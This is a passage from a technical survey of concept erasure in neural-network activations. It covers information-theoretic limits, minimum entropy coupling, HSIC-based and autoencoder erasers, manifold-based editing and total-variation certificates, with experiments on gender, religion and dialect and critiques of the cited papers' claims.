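The bound on utility follows from the first assumption, provided the entropies are finite. The information that Z carries about X and C together can be split in two ways:

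I(Z;X) + I(Z;C|X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C).

The second term on the left is zero, because once X is known, C has no further effect on Z. Perfect erasure means that I(Z;C) is zero too. What remains is

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|C) ≤ H(X|C).

Utility reaches this limit when Z and C together determine X. Conditional autoencoders, which give C to the decoder separately, rely on the same idea.

The entropy of X is H(X|C) + I(X;C), so perfect erasure loses at least I(X;C). If X determines C, this minimum is the concept's entropy. It is 1 bit for a balanced yes-or-no attribute, 0.47 bits if nine people in ten belong to one group, and 2.58 bits for six equally common religions.

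### Four activations

The paper's example has two equally common groups. Activations x₁ and x₂ occur only in the first group, and x₃ and x₄ only in the second. If all four are equally likely, X has 2 bits of entropy. One of those bits is the concept, so at most 1 bit can survive perfect erasure.

An eraser can reach this limit by sending x₁ and x₃ to z₁, and x₂ and x₄ to z₂. Each group produces z₁ half the time, so Z carries no information about the group. Anyone who knows both Z and the group can work out X exactly.

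The same approach works whenever the groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order. If x₁ and x₄ each make up three quarters of their group, the eraser should send both to the same output, which keeps h(1/4) = 0.81 bits and leaks nothing. Pairing x₁ with x₃ would leak 0.19 bits, because their shared output z₁ would be three times as common in the first group as in the second. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call an eraser that matches the groups correctly a perfect erasure function.

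### The erasure funnel

Sometimes a small leak is acceptable. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define relaxed erasure as reaching the smallest possible leakage, ε(u), for a required utility of at least u. They call the function ε(u) the erasure funnel; in privacy research it is the privacy funnel. Calmon and colleagues prove that

max(0, u − H(X|C)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(X;C)/H(X).

The lower limit on leakage follows from the equation above. Utility is the sum of the leakage, I(Z;C), and I(Z;X|C). The second term can't exceed H(X|C), so any utility beyond H(X|C) must come from leakage. The upper limit comes from an eraser that releases X unchanged with probability u/H(X) and otherwise releases a blank. It has utility u and leaks a fraction u/H(X) of I(X;C), so the eraser that leaks least at utility u can't leak more than that.

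In the example with four equally likely activations, the bounds put the minimum leakage for a utility of 1.5 bits between 0.5 and 0.75 bits. The true minimum is 0.5 bits, which an eraser achieves by releasing X half the time and the perfectly erased Z otherwise. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* at one point calls the upper bound the minimum leakage, but in this example the upper bound is 50% higher than the true minimum.

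### Unequal groups and minimum entropy coupling

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ each have probability 1/2 in the first group, while x₃ and x₄ have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 in the second. The bound is the average of 1 and 0.81 bits, or 0.91 bits. No one-to-one matching gives both groups the same output distribution, so the eraser must sometimes choose its output at random.

If both groups produce z₁ and z₂ equally often, the first group can keep its one-to-one mapping and its full bit. In the second group, the eraser has to split x₃. It sends x₃ to z₁ two-thirds of the time and to z₂ otherwise, and always sends x₄ to z₂. The combinations (x₃, z₁), (x₃, z₂) and (x₄, z₂) then have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

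A joint distribution like this, with fixed totals for each activation and each output, is a coupling. The information it keeps is

H(activations) + H(outputs) − H(combinations),

which here is 0.81 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.31 bits. The first two terms are fixed, so the best choice is the minimum entropy coupling, whose combinations have the lowest entropy. Choosing the output without looking at the activation would give the combinations an entropy of 1.81 bits and keep nothing. Averaged over the two groups, the eraser keeps (1 + 0.31)/2 = 0.66 bits.

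Finding a minimum entropy coupling is NP-hard in general. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum. It takes the largest remaining probability in each distribution, assigns the smaller of the two to that pair of outcomes, subtracts that amount from both, and repeats. On this example, it finds the coupling above.

The eraser also needs a good target output distribution. The paper tests each group's distribution and one found by Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier trials to choose the next. It leaves open how to find the best distribution. For perfect privacy, *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (2024) cites earlier work that found the optimal mechanism by solving a linear problem.

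### Reaching the bound with unequal groups

In the example, an eraser with a third output reaches the bound even though the groups are unequal. It sends x₁ to z₁ and splits x₂ evenly between z₂ and z₃. It sends x₃ to z₁ with probability 2/3 and otherwise to z₂, and it sends x₄ to z₃. Both groups then produce z₁, z₂ and z₃ with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and anyone who knows the group can recover X from Z. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* says that unequal groups cannot reach the bound, but its argument assumes that an activation always goes to the same output, which isn't true of the paper's own eraser for unequal groups.

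| Output probabilities | Information kept (bits) |
|---|---|
| 3/4, 1/4 | 0.56 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.66 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.91 |

Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026) point out in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* that an eraser can always reach the bound if X determines C. *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024) likewise reports that its bounds for perfect privacy are tight in this case. If the two groups are women and men, for example, the eraser can release a pair of activations for each person, with the first place reserved for women and the second for men. It puts a woman's real activation in the first place and fills the second with a random activation from the men's distribution. For a man it does the reverse. The pairs have the same distribution for both groups, so they reveal nothing about gender, but anyone who knows the person's gender can pick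 out the real activation.

This eraser achieves the highest possible I(Z;X), but a recruiter who receives the pair can't tell which of the two candidates is real. The bound includes information that only someone who already knows the concept can use.

### When the activation doesn't settle the concept

The fourth assumption matters because many real activations occur in both groups. Consider again the friend who misreports a fair coin toss one time in ten, and let C be the toss and X the report. The bound H(X|C) is 0.47 bits, but perfect erasure leaves nothing. Suppose the eraser produces some output with probability a after "heads" and b after "tails". Independence from the toss requires

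0.9a + 0.1b = 0.1a + 0.9b,

so a must equal b, and the eraser has to ignore the report.

Calmon and colleagues work out when any information can survive. Some can if there is a non-constant function f of X that averages zero in every group, because the eraser can then release the outcome of a coin flip whose probability of heads is 1/2 plus a small multiple of f(X). The outcome depends on X, but in each group it is heads exactly half the time. Finding f means solving one linear equation per group with one unknown per activation, so a solution always exists if there are more activations than groups. This is why the fifth assumption guarantees some utility, though the guaranteed amount may be tiny. Calmon and colleagues warn that the result may fail for infinite sets.

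Coban and colleagues show when the full H(X|C) can survive. Each activation must have the same probability in every group where it occurs, and with two groups this condition is also sufficient. For example, the full H(X|C) cannot survive if a type of résumé occurs among both men and women but is five times as common among men. With three or more groups the condition may not be sufficient, and deciding whether the full H(X|C) can survive is NP-complete. Their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of groups but only polynomially with the number of activations, so the running time is manageable when the concept has few values.

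Allowing a small leak can preserve much more information. Suppose the friend reports ten tosses, and the eraser outputs only whether the number of reported heads is even. This output gives 1 bit of information about the reports and leaks roughly 0.008 bits about the tosses, whereas perfect erasure would still leave no information about the reports. Calmon and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable ratio of leaked to useful information shrinks at least exponentially with the number of independent samples, unless C determines X.

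### Synthetic data, word vectors and GPT-4 embeddings

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their method on synthetic data that satisfied the assumptions. They gave each of two groups its own set of random points in three dimensions and sampled 10,000 activations per group. They then used neural networks to predict the group and the original point from Z, to estimate leakage and utility.

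When the groups had matching probabilities, the method reached the bound with no measurable leakage. LEACE and nullspace projection kept a lot of information but leaked the concept. Two nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, removed the concept but compressed the activations into a small region, which lost much of their utility. When the groups had unequal probabilities, the method still erased the concept but fell short of the bound, and Bayesian optimisation improved utility slightly. The paper treats this shortfall as expected, but a better output distribution could have eliminated it.

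In the real-data tests, the researchers removed gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments about Buddhists, Christians, Hindus, Jews, Muslims and other religious groups. The paper calls these embeddings GPT-4 representations. For these long vectors, the researchers measured utility by how accurately a neural network could reconstruct the original vector from the edited one.

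In both tests the method leaked less than all its rivals, but its utility was similar to that of the nonlinear erasers, without the clear advantage it had shown on synthetic data. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that this is because they had to estimate the group distributions from samples. On GloVe, the version with Bayesian optimisation also leaked slightly less than the version without it. Both versions should leak exactly nothing, so either the measurements were noisy or the guarantee failed on real data. Bayesian optimisation didn't help on the comment embeddings, which the researchers attribute to the embeddings' 3,072 dimensions.

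They also used the edited embeddings to predict how toxic each comment was. The predictions depended much less on religion than they did with other methods, and the prediction error rose only slightly. The embeddings evidently kept some information about toxicity, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

### Estimating the distributions

The researchers estimated the group distributions with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each sample and adds up the bumps. This works poorly in thousands of dimensions because the samples are too sparse. Classifying each of 3,072 numbers as only "high" or "low" gives more than 10⁹²⁴ combinations, and almost all of them will be empty in any dataset. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the chosen width of the bumps.

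Errors in the estimated probabilities cause leakage. Suppose the eraser with three outputs is designed for x₃ and x₄ to have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, but the true values are 0.6 and 0.4. The second group then produces the three outputs with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. This leaks only 0.019 bits, but it lets an attacker guess the group correctly 57.5% of the time.

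Treating the samples themselves as the full set of possible activations avoids the estimation but makes the guarantee nearly meaningless. Suppose a sample contains 10,000 activations from women and 10,000 from men, all different. Pairing each woman's activation with a randomly chosen man's and giving both the same output erases gender perfectly from the sample, while keeping 13.3 of the 14.3 bits needed to identify an activation. But this mapping is defined only for those 20,000 activations, so it can't be applied to a new person's.

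### The same bits, but a useless activation

Random pairing also reveals a problem with using mutual information to measure utility. Mutual information stays the same when a variable's values are relabeled one-to-one, even if the relabeling scrambles their order or the distances between them. But the network's later layers were trained on activations in which particular directions and distances had a meaning, so they may not be able to use the information that survives.

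Suppose an activation records gender and one of eight equally common levels of experience, and the task is to find applicants at level 5 or above. H(X|C) is 3 bits. One eraser keeps the level and deletes the gender. Another does the same but reverses the men's levels, so level 1 becomes 8, level 2 becomes 7, and so on. Both erase gender perfectly and keep 3 bits.

After the first edit, the task is as easy as before. After the second, an output of 7 could mean a woman at level 7 or a man at level 2. Every output could likewise mean either of two people, only one of whom qualifies, so no later layer can do better than chance, even with retraining. The levels can be paired in 40,320 ways, which all rank equally under the theory.

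The number of bits lost is a poor guide to the damage for another reason. An embedding of 3,072 numbers stored at 32 bits each can hold up to 98,304 bits, but the task may need the one bit that is lost.

### Erasure for a known task

If the task is known in advance, one can protect the information it needs and require independence only for what the network releases. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, say that a network has unlearned a feature C if its output Ŷ is independent of C. Their relaxed definition allows I(Ŷ;C) to be at most ε, and requires the task loss to be within δ of the best achievable. The second condition rules out a network that gives everyone the same answer. Training minimises

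(1 − λ) · task loss + λ · I(Ŷ;C),

where λ sets the weight on independence.

A limit on I(Ŷ;C) applies to anything computed from the output alone, but not to the hidden layers. It is also weaker for small groups. If a group makes up a share p of the population, the KL divergence between its outputs and the whole population's can be as large as I(Ŷ;C)/p. If I(Ŷ;C) is 0.01 nats, this maximum is 0.02 nats for a group that makes up half the population and 1 nat for a group that makes up 1%.

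Independence can increase errors if the correct answers differ between groups. In the chest X-ray study by He and colleagues, collapsed lungs were 77 percentage points more common in images with a chest tube than in those without. A yes-or-no detector that is independent of the tube must report a collapsed lung equally often in both groups, so its error rates in the two groups add up to at least 77 percentage points. Xu and Strohmer keep this conflict out of their measure of utility by measuring the task loss within each group, as if the reader also had access to C.

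For some measures of utility, Xu and Strohmer derive an exact solution that changes the data rather than the output. It moves every group to a common distribution, the Wasserstein barycentre, which minimises the average squared distance moved. If one group has scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other has 3, 4, 5 and 6, both become 2, 3, 4 and 5, and everyone keeps their rank within their group. Like a perfect erasure function, this edit allows someone who knows C to recover X, but it doesn't scramble the order. But the edit requires knowing each person's group, and computing the barycentre is NP-hard in general. For photographs, Xu and Strohmer approximate the moves with neural networks.

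They tested the training method on data about income, reoffending, bank marketing and smiling faces, with gender, race or marital status as the feature to unlearn. It gave the best trade-off between accuracy and independence on the income and reoffending data, and came slightly behind an earlier barycentre method on the other two. But they measured independence by the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities. That gap can be zero while the predictions still reveal the group, and the equal means that LEACE produces have the same limitation.

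## Erasing concepts against nonlinear classifiers

Erasing a concept exactly requires knowing how common each activation is in each group, which nobody knows for a real network. Researchers therefore train an eraser on examples and test the result with nonlinear classifiers. Most of the methods from 2025 and 2026 use the benchmark Bias in Bios, which contains about 400,000 short online biographies. The aim is to remove a person's gender from a language model's activations while keeping their profession, which is one of 28.

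### Defeating the training adversary

An obvious way to erase an unwanted attribute is to train the encoder, the network that produces the activations, together with two classifiers. One predicts the task label, and the other, called the adversary, predicts that attribute. Each update changes the encoder so that the task classifier does better and the adversary does worse.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to prevent an adversary from predicting a demographic attribute from its activations. By the end of training, the adversary could do little better than guess. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new classifier on its activations, which could still recover the attribute.

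An adversary can fail even when the activations have lost no information. Suppose a number in the activation is positive for one group and negative for the other, and the adversary has learned this rule. If the encoder flips the sign, the adversary is always wrong, but the number still determines the group. Once the adversary adjusts, the encoder can flip the sign again. A classifier trained after the encoder has stopped changing can learn the rule more easily because the sign no longer flips.

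### Linear erasure in a kernel space

Other researchers extended linear erasure with kernels. A kernel measures the similarity of two activations by comparing long lists of features computed from them, such as squares and products of their numbers. A linear classifier on these features can draw curved boundaries between the original activations, so it seems natural to run a linear eraser on the features too.

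The earlier example of two equally common groups with standard deviations of 1 and 3 shows why this doesn't work. Let the features be the number x and its square. The average of x is 0 in both groups, but the average of x² is 1 in the narrow group and 9 in the wide one. LEACE replaces x² with its overall average, 5, and leaves x unchanged. No linear classifier can then separate the groups, but a nonlinear classifier can still recover x² by squaring x.

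Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, object that earlier kernel erasers stop only classifiers that are linear in the chosen features. These erasers would guarantee independence from the concept only if the features were roughly normally distributed. They instead look for a new activation Z that reveals nothing about the concept, whatever features an attacker computes from it.

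### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

If Z and C are independent, every function of Z has zero covariance with every function of C. If they are dependent, at least one pair of functions has a nonzero covariance. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, checks a large family of functions at once and adds up the squared covariances. For n examples, the usual estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) tr(KHLH),

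where K holds the kernel similarity of every pair of activations, L holds the similarity of every pair of concept values, H subtracts the averages and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

A kernel is characteristic if its functions can distinguish any two different distributions. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²), is characteristic. With characteristic kernels, the population HSIC is zero only if Z and C are independent, in which case I(Z;C) is also zero.

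For a yes-or-no concept the formula becomes easier to read. Let L be 1 for two people from the same group and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of one group. HSIC is then 2p²(1 − p)² times

(average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 0) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups).

This last quantity is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, MMD². In the example with two spreads, with σ = 1, the three averages are 0.577, 0.229 and 0.302, so MMD² is about 0.20. HSIC therefore detects a difference that LEACE does not remove, because LEACE only compares means.

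A value near zero is harder to interpret. Dividing every activation in the example by 100 while keeping σ at 1 reduces MMD² from 0.20 to 0.0000005, although the activations reveal exactly as much about the group as before. The erasers that use HSIC therefore rescale each vector to a fixed length first. Even then, HSIC can be tiny if the activations of two groups alternate on a very fine grid, although no activation value occurs in both groups. No general formula converts a small HSIC into a limit on an attacker's accuracy.

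Researchers also have only a sample of the population, and they usually replace the kernel with a few thousand random features to save memory. A finite list of features cannot distinguish every pair of distributions, so even an estimate of exactly zero would not prove independence.

### Obliviator's two steps

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, works in rounds. In each round, a small neural network first turns the current activations Xⁱ into Z. Training minimises

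HSIC(Z, C) − τ₁ HSIC(Z, Xⁱ) − τ₂ HSIC(Z, X) − τ₃ HSIC(Z, Y),

where X is the original activation, Y is the task label and the τs are weights. The first term removes the attribute and the others preserve information. An unsupervised version leaves out the last term, for cases where the task is unknown.

The round ends with a realignment. Obliviator takes the kernel's functions of Z that have no covariance with the attribute and finds those that vary most closely with Xⁱ, X and Y. Their values become the activations for the next round. The realignment strengthens faint signals about the task, which would otherwise tend to disappear because each HSIC term adds many signals into one number. When Akbari and colleagues replaced the rounds with a single long training run, gender accuracy fell but levelled off above chance.

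Each round yields an accuracy for the attribute and one for the task, and these pairs form a curve. Akbari and colleagues drew such curves for Bias in Bios and for two sets of tweets, in which dialect stands in for the author's race. On all three, Obliviator reduced the attribute probes' accuracy to about that of always guessing the larger group. With the best earlier method, the probes' accuracy stayed 8 to 14 percentage points higher. The final drop to chance took the longest. With BERT activations and no profession labels, Obliviator lowered gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% in 22 seconds, but took 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

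The curves also depend on the model. With profession labels, erasing gender from the activations of DeepSeek, a much larger model than BERT, hardly reduced profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects how a particular model has mixed the two attributes, not necessarily how they are linked in the world.

However, a correlation in the data can make some loss of accuracy unavoidable. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues removed race from tweets until a probe could predict it with 55% accuracy. A classifier could still predict sentiment with 74.5% accuracy when happy and sad tweets had the same mix of dialects, but only 57.8% when 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. They attribute the drop to a biased estimate of HSIC, but even with a perfect estimate, no classifier whose predictions are independent of race could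 exceed 70% accuracy on data with this skew.

Task accuracy can stay high after erasure even when little other information survives. At one stage of erasure from a version of BERT trained to recognise professions, only three numbers per biography remained. A probe could still predict the profession from them about 85% of the time, but three numbers can hold little of a biography's other content.

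One trial by Akbari and colleagues shows why they test with more than one kind of classifier. They trained a deeper encoder without the realignment step, and neural-network probes did no better than chance on its activations. But a support vector machine, which compares each new activation with stored examples, was right about 80% of the time. After they compressed the same activations with the realignment step, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine had. The information had been present before realignment, but in a form that was hard for the networks to learn. A fixed function can mix two groups very finely without making them overlap, so a suitable classifier can still separate them.

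The proof behind Obliviator establishes only what an HSIC of zero means. There is no proof that training reaches zero, and Akbari and colleagues describe guaranteeing optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

### An autoencoder that receives the concept separately

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, still use HSIC to remove the concept, but use reconstruction to preserve information. They object to using HSIC for preservation because rescaling Z changes its HSIC with X but not its mutual information with X, so maximising HSIC does not necessarily maximise mutual information.

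An autoencoder consists of an encoder e, which turns an input into a code, and a decoder d, which tries to reconstruct the input from the code. Here the code is the erased activation, Z = e(X), and the decoder also receives the true value of the concept. Training minimises

average of ‖X − d(Z, C)‖² + λ HSIC(Z, C),

where λ sets the weight on independence. Because the decoder gets the concept separately, it can reconstruct X perfectly even if Z contains no trace of C. Without this extra input, the two terms would conflict, since Z would have to carry the concept to allow a perfect reconstruction.

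Reconstruction is the right target because, if Z is independent of C,

I(X;Z) = H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty about X that remains given both Z and C, and it is zero when the reconstruction is perfect. The information Z keeps about X is then H(X|C), the maximum for any perfectly erased activation.

The theorem of Simai and colleagues describes an idealised case. It assumes that each activation comes from a formula X = f(U, C), where U stands for everything apart from the concept, and that different combinations of U and C always give different activations. It also assumes that U is independent of C and that all variables are discrete. If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C in the whole population, then

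I(X;Z) = H(X|C) = H(U),

and no other code that is a fixed function of X and independent of C keeps more information about X. Simai and colleagues call this perfect nonlinear guardedness.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that a code that meets both conditions loses no information unnecessarily. It assumes that Z and C are independent, so it doesn't show that the concept is gone. Simai and colleagues say that training on a finite sample may not satisfy these conditions.

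For discrete activations, the assumption about U means that every group has the same list of probabilities. If the lists differ, no encoder can allow perfect reconstruction without leaking, because it must give each activation in a group a different code, and the codes then have the same probabilities as that group's activations.

Simai and colleagues also prove that when reconstruction is imperfect, the average squared error in recovering U is at most a constant times the reconstruction error, provided that small changes in X never correspond to large changes in U. This limits the loss of useful content, but there is no matching result for leakage when Z is only nearly independent of C.

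One experiment tested erasure when U and C are related, using artificial data with three content variables and a concept that depended increasingly on one of them. A neural-network probe could not predict the concept from the code at any strength of dependence. As the dependence grew, the eraser removed more of the related variable from the code but kept the other two almost perfectly, as a good eraser should.

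Like the erasers that pair activations at random, a perfect autoencoder could give a very experienced woman the same code as an inexperienced man. The theorem allows this because the decoder receives the group along with the code. Simai and colleagues exclude it by assuming that no reshuffling of U leaves its distribution unchanged. They call this assumption mild, but it fails for every continuous distribution, because reversing the ranks leaves the distribution unchanged. U was normally distributed in the artificial data, which violates the assumption, but the autoencoder still paired activations correctly. When the decoder received a different concept value, its output had a squared error of 0.011 relative to the correct counterpart, compared with 1.53 for the unedited activation.

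### The autoencoder on Bias in Bios

In the biographies, 53.7% of the people are men, so a gender probe with no information would be right 53.7% of the time. With BERT activations, the autoencoder, which never used profession labels, reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, while profession accuracy fell from roughly 80% to about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The autoencoder also did better than Obliviator with three other language models.

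| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

These figures come from a neural-network probe with five hidden layers. Simai and colleagues trained it three times per run and kept the highest gender accuracy. On BERT, three other kinds of classifier did about equally well, with gender accuracies between 54.3% and 56.8%. The choice of classifier mattered more on one of the tweet datasets. Guessing the dialect would be right 50.1% of the time, while a neural network with four layers was right 52.9% of the time and a classifier that looks up the nearest examples reached 57.3%.

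They also tested for independence on the two tweet datasets. Their test compares the HSIC of held-out data with its value after randomly shuffling the concept labels, and has a 5% false alarm rate. It detected no dependence in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With 20 samples of 5,000, it detected dependence 13 times in one dataset and 10 times in the other, compared with about one false alarm expected by chance. The codes are therefore not independent of the concept, although detecting the dependence takes thousands of examples.

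### Returning the code to the network

The autoencoder's code, Z, has 512 numbers, so it doesn't fit into a network that expects, say, 768. Instead, one can give the network the decoder's output, computed with the same concept value for every input. This output depends only on Z, so it contains no more information about the concept than Z does.

Simai and colleagues tried this on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, with toxicity as the concept. They replaced the final-layer activation at every word with the decoder's "non-toxic" version. The resulting text was unusable, and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the original model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding with the original concept value did similar damage, so reconstruction errors were the cause. Using a code of 2,048 numbers brought perplexity down to 10.9.

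To generate text, they therefore kept the original activation and added only the difference between the decoder's "non-toxic" and "toxic" outputs. With this change, perplexity was 3.81 and the average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074. This is useful for steering a model, but it does not erase the concept, because the sum still includes the original activation.

The same experiments show how an edit can hide a concept from probes without removing it. One of the rival steering methods shifts and stretches the toxic activations to match the mean and covariance of the non-toxic ones. Fresh probes then predicted toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, down from 86.8% before the edit. When Simai and colleagues reversed the edit, accuracy rose to 84.9%. An invertible edit leaves the mutual information between the activations and toxicity unchanged, so this one only made toxicity harder for the probes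 to detect. The autoencoder's full replacement has no inverse, and probe accuracy for it stayed at 77.1%. Some of that accuracy is unavoidable if the edit preserves the text's topic, because the topic alone predicts toxicity 71.4% of the time.

### Small steps among natural activations

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the idea that natural activations fill only a thin, curved region of the space of possible activations, called a manifold. An edit that leaves this region may damage information that nobody thought to protect. Their method moves each activation along the region in small steps:

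1. Train a neural-network probe to predict the concept, and find the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the probe's output most.
2. Find the nearest unedited activations and the main directions in which they differ from one another. These directions span the tangent space, a flat approximation of the manifold near that point.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies in the tangent space, with more weight on directions in which the neighbours vary a lot.
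4. Reduce the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The method repeats steps 2 to 4 for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds, because an edit that works against one probe may leave information that another can use. Unlike Obliviator's output, the edited activation keeps its original length and can be fed directly back into the network. The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most.

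Avitan and colleagues tested 119 settings. Thirty-nine pair each of 13 language models with each of three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user). The other 80 use celebrity photographs, with 40 facial attributes and two sets of control attributes for each. The researchers limited how much accuracy the control task could lose, for example to one percentage point. For each method, they then chose the round within that limit whose concept accuracy was closest to chance.

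The table shows results for the 39 text settings. "Excess" is the average number of percentage points by which a fresh probe beats always guessing the larger group. "At chance" is the number of settings where the probe scores within half a point of that baseline, out of those where the method stayed within the limit.

| Method | Excess, 1-point limit | At chance | Excess, 3-point limit | At chance |
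|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |
| MANCE++ without the tangent space | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 9.8 | 11 of 30 |

The difference was largest for gender. When profession accuracy was allowed to fall by up to five points, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance on 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator did so on none. The tests on photographs used the five most closely related attributes as controls, with a one-point limit. MANCE++ stayed within that limit for 19 of the 40 attributes and Obliviator for two.

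Avitan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the tangent space, but the version without it also has no limit on distance and uses the same step size for every activation. Either change could explain the worse results. The comparison with Obliviator is also unclear, because according to another table in the paper, Obliviator stayed within the one-point limit in only 13 text settings, not 39. The small samples of 7,200 training examples may also have worsened Obliviator's results, since Akbari and colleagues found that it works better when it estimates HSIC from more data at once.

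Avitan and colleagues chose the round using the test data, which makes the results look better than they are. With many rounds, there are many chances for one to land near the baseline by luck. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about one percentage point with 2,400 test examples and about three with the 300 test photographs, so a result within half a point of chance is weak evidence of complete erasure.

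The final probe is a small neural network, the same type of classifier that guided the edits. If the edits mixed the groups finely, as Akbari and colleagues' deeper encoder did, the probe could miss the remaining information. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a fixed protocol and don't prove any limit on leakage.

### Density matching

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger minimise MMD² directly to give the two groups' activations the same distribution. They restrict the eraser to an orthogonal projection, which deletes some directions and leaves the others unchanged. This prevents it from lowering MMD² by shrinking all the activations, as an unrestricted network could. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

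The method works better after a first pass with LEACE, because matching distributions alone tends to leave strong linear signals behind. Its restriction to projections hurts its performance when the network encodes a concept nonlinearly. To remove race from the activations for tweets, Saillenfest and Lemberger cut them from 300 dimensions to 15. A probe still identified the race label 57.2% of the time, and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%. The older nonlinear erasers FaRM and KRaM did better on both measures, with 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment.

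The projection did better than these two methods on Bias in Bios. The table combines its results with those of Simai and colleagues, all for BERT.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
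| Density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

Density matching appears to beat Obliviator here, but the two sources measure leakage differently. Saillenfest and Lemberger average over five runs of a standard neural network from the scikit-learn library. Akbari and colleagues consider such probes too weak, as do Simai and colleagues. Both groups use larger networks and keep the highest gender accuracy they find. When Simai and colleagues tested density matching with their own probe, it either leaked more or lost more profession accuracy than the autoencoder.

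The papers also differ in which training runs they report. Akbari and colleagues show Obliviator's worst curve from several runs, while Simai and colleagues show the best of five for every method, so figures from different papers aren't comparable even when they use the same dataset. No one has compared MANCE with the autoencoder, though each had the best results in its own paper. Llama 3.2 1B is the only language model on which both papers tested gender erasure, and Avitan and colleagues used activations from its middle layer and a sample of only 12,000 biographies.

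### Erasers found by language-model agents

d_model, a group that trains language-model agents to study the inside of neural networks, had its agents invent erasure algorithms. It reports that they can outperform LEACE against nonlinear probes while changing the activations just as little. LEACE is a modest opponent in this contest, since it protects only against linear classifiers. The group concludes that agents can do good research of this kind if they have a good quantitative target.

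Such a target is hard to find for nonlinear erasure. If agents search for algorithms that lower a probe's accuracy, they may find ones that only make the concept hard for that probe to learn, as Elazar and Goldberg's encoder did to its adversary. A fair test of any algorithm they find would use several kinds of classifier that were not used in the search, and would also try to reverse the edit.

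## Encoders with certificates against every classifier

Even when one probe can't predict gender from an activation, another classifier may be able to. This is a practical problem in fair representation learning, where a data producer turns each person's record into a vector and passes it to other organisations, which train their own classifiers. The producer can't test those classifiers in advance, so some researchers compute a certificate, an upper limit on how well any classifier can predict a sensitive attribute from the vectors.

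### Total variation distance

Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the edited activation Z in two groups. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |P₀(z) − P₁(z)|,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous activations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no activation occurs in both groups.

Suppose a classifier answers "group 1" for every activation in some set A. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, is

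½ [P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)] = ½ [1 + P₁(A) − P₀(A)].

The difference P₁(A) − P₀(A) is largest when A contains exactly the activations that are more common in group 1. Both distributions add up to 1, so group 1's surplus on A equals its deficit everywhere else. Each is half of the total difference, which is TV. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore

(1 + TV)/2.

The optimal attacker reaches it by always guessing the group in which the activation is more common. For example, suppose there are three possible activations.

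| Activation | Share of women | Share of men | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.5 | 0.2 | Woman |
| z₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 | Either |
| z₃ | 0.2 | 0.5 | Man |

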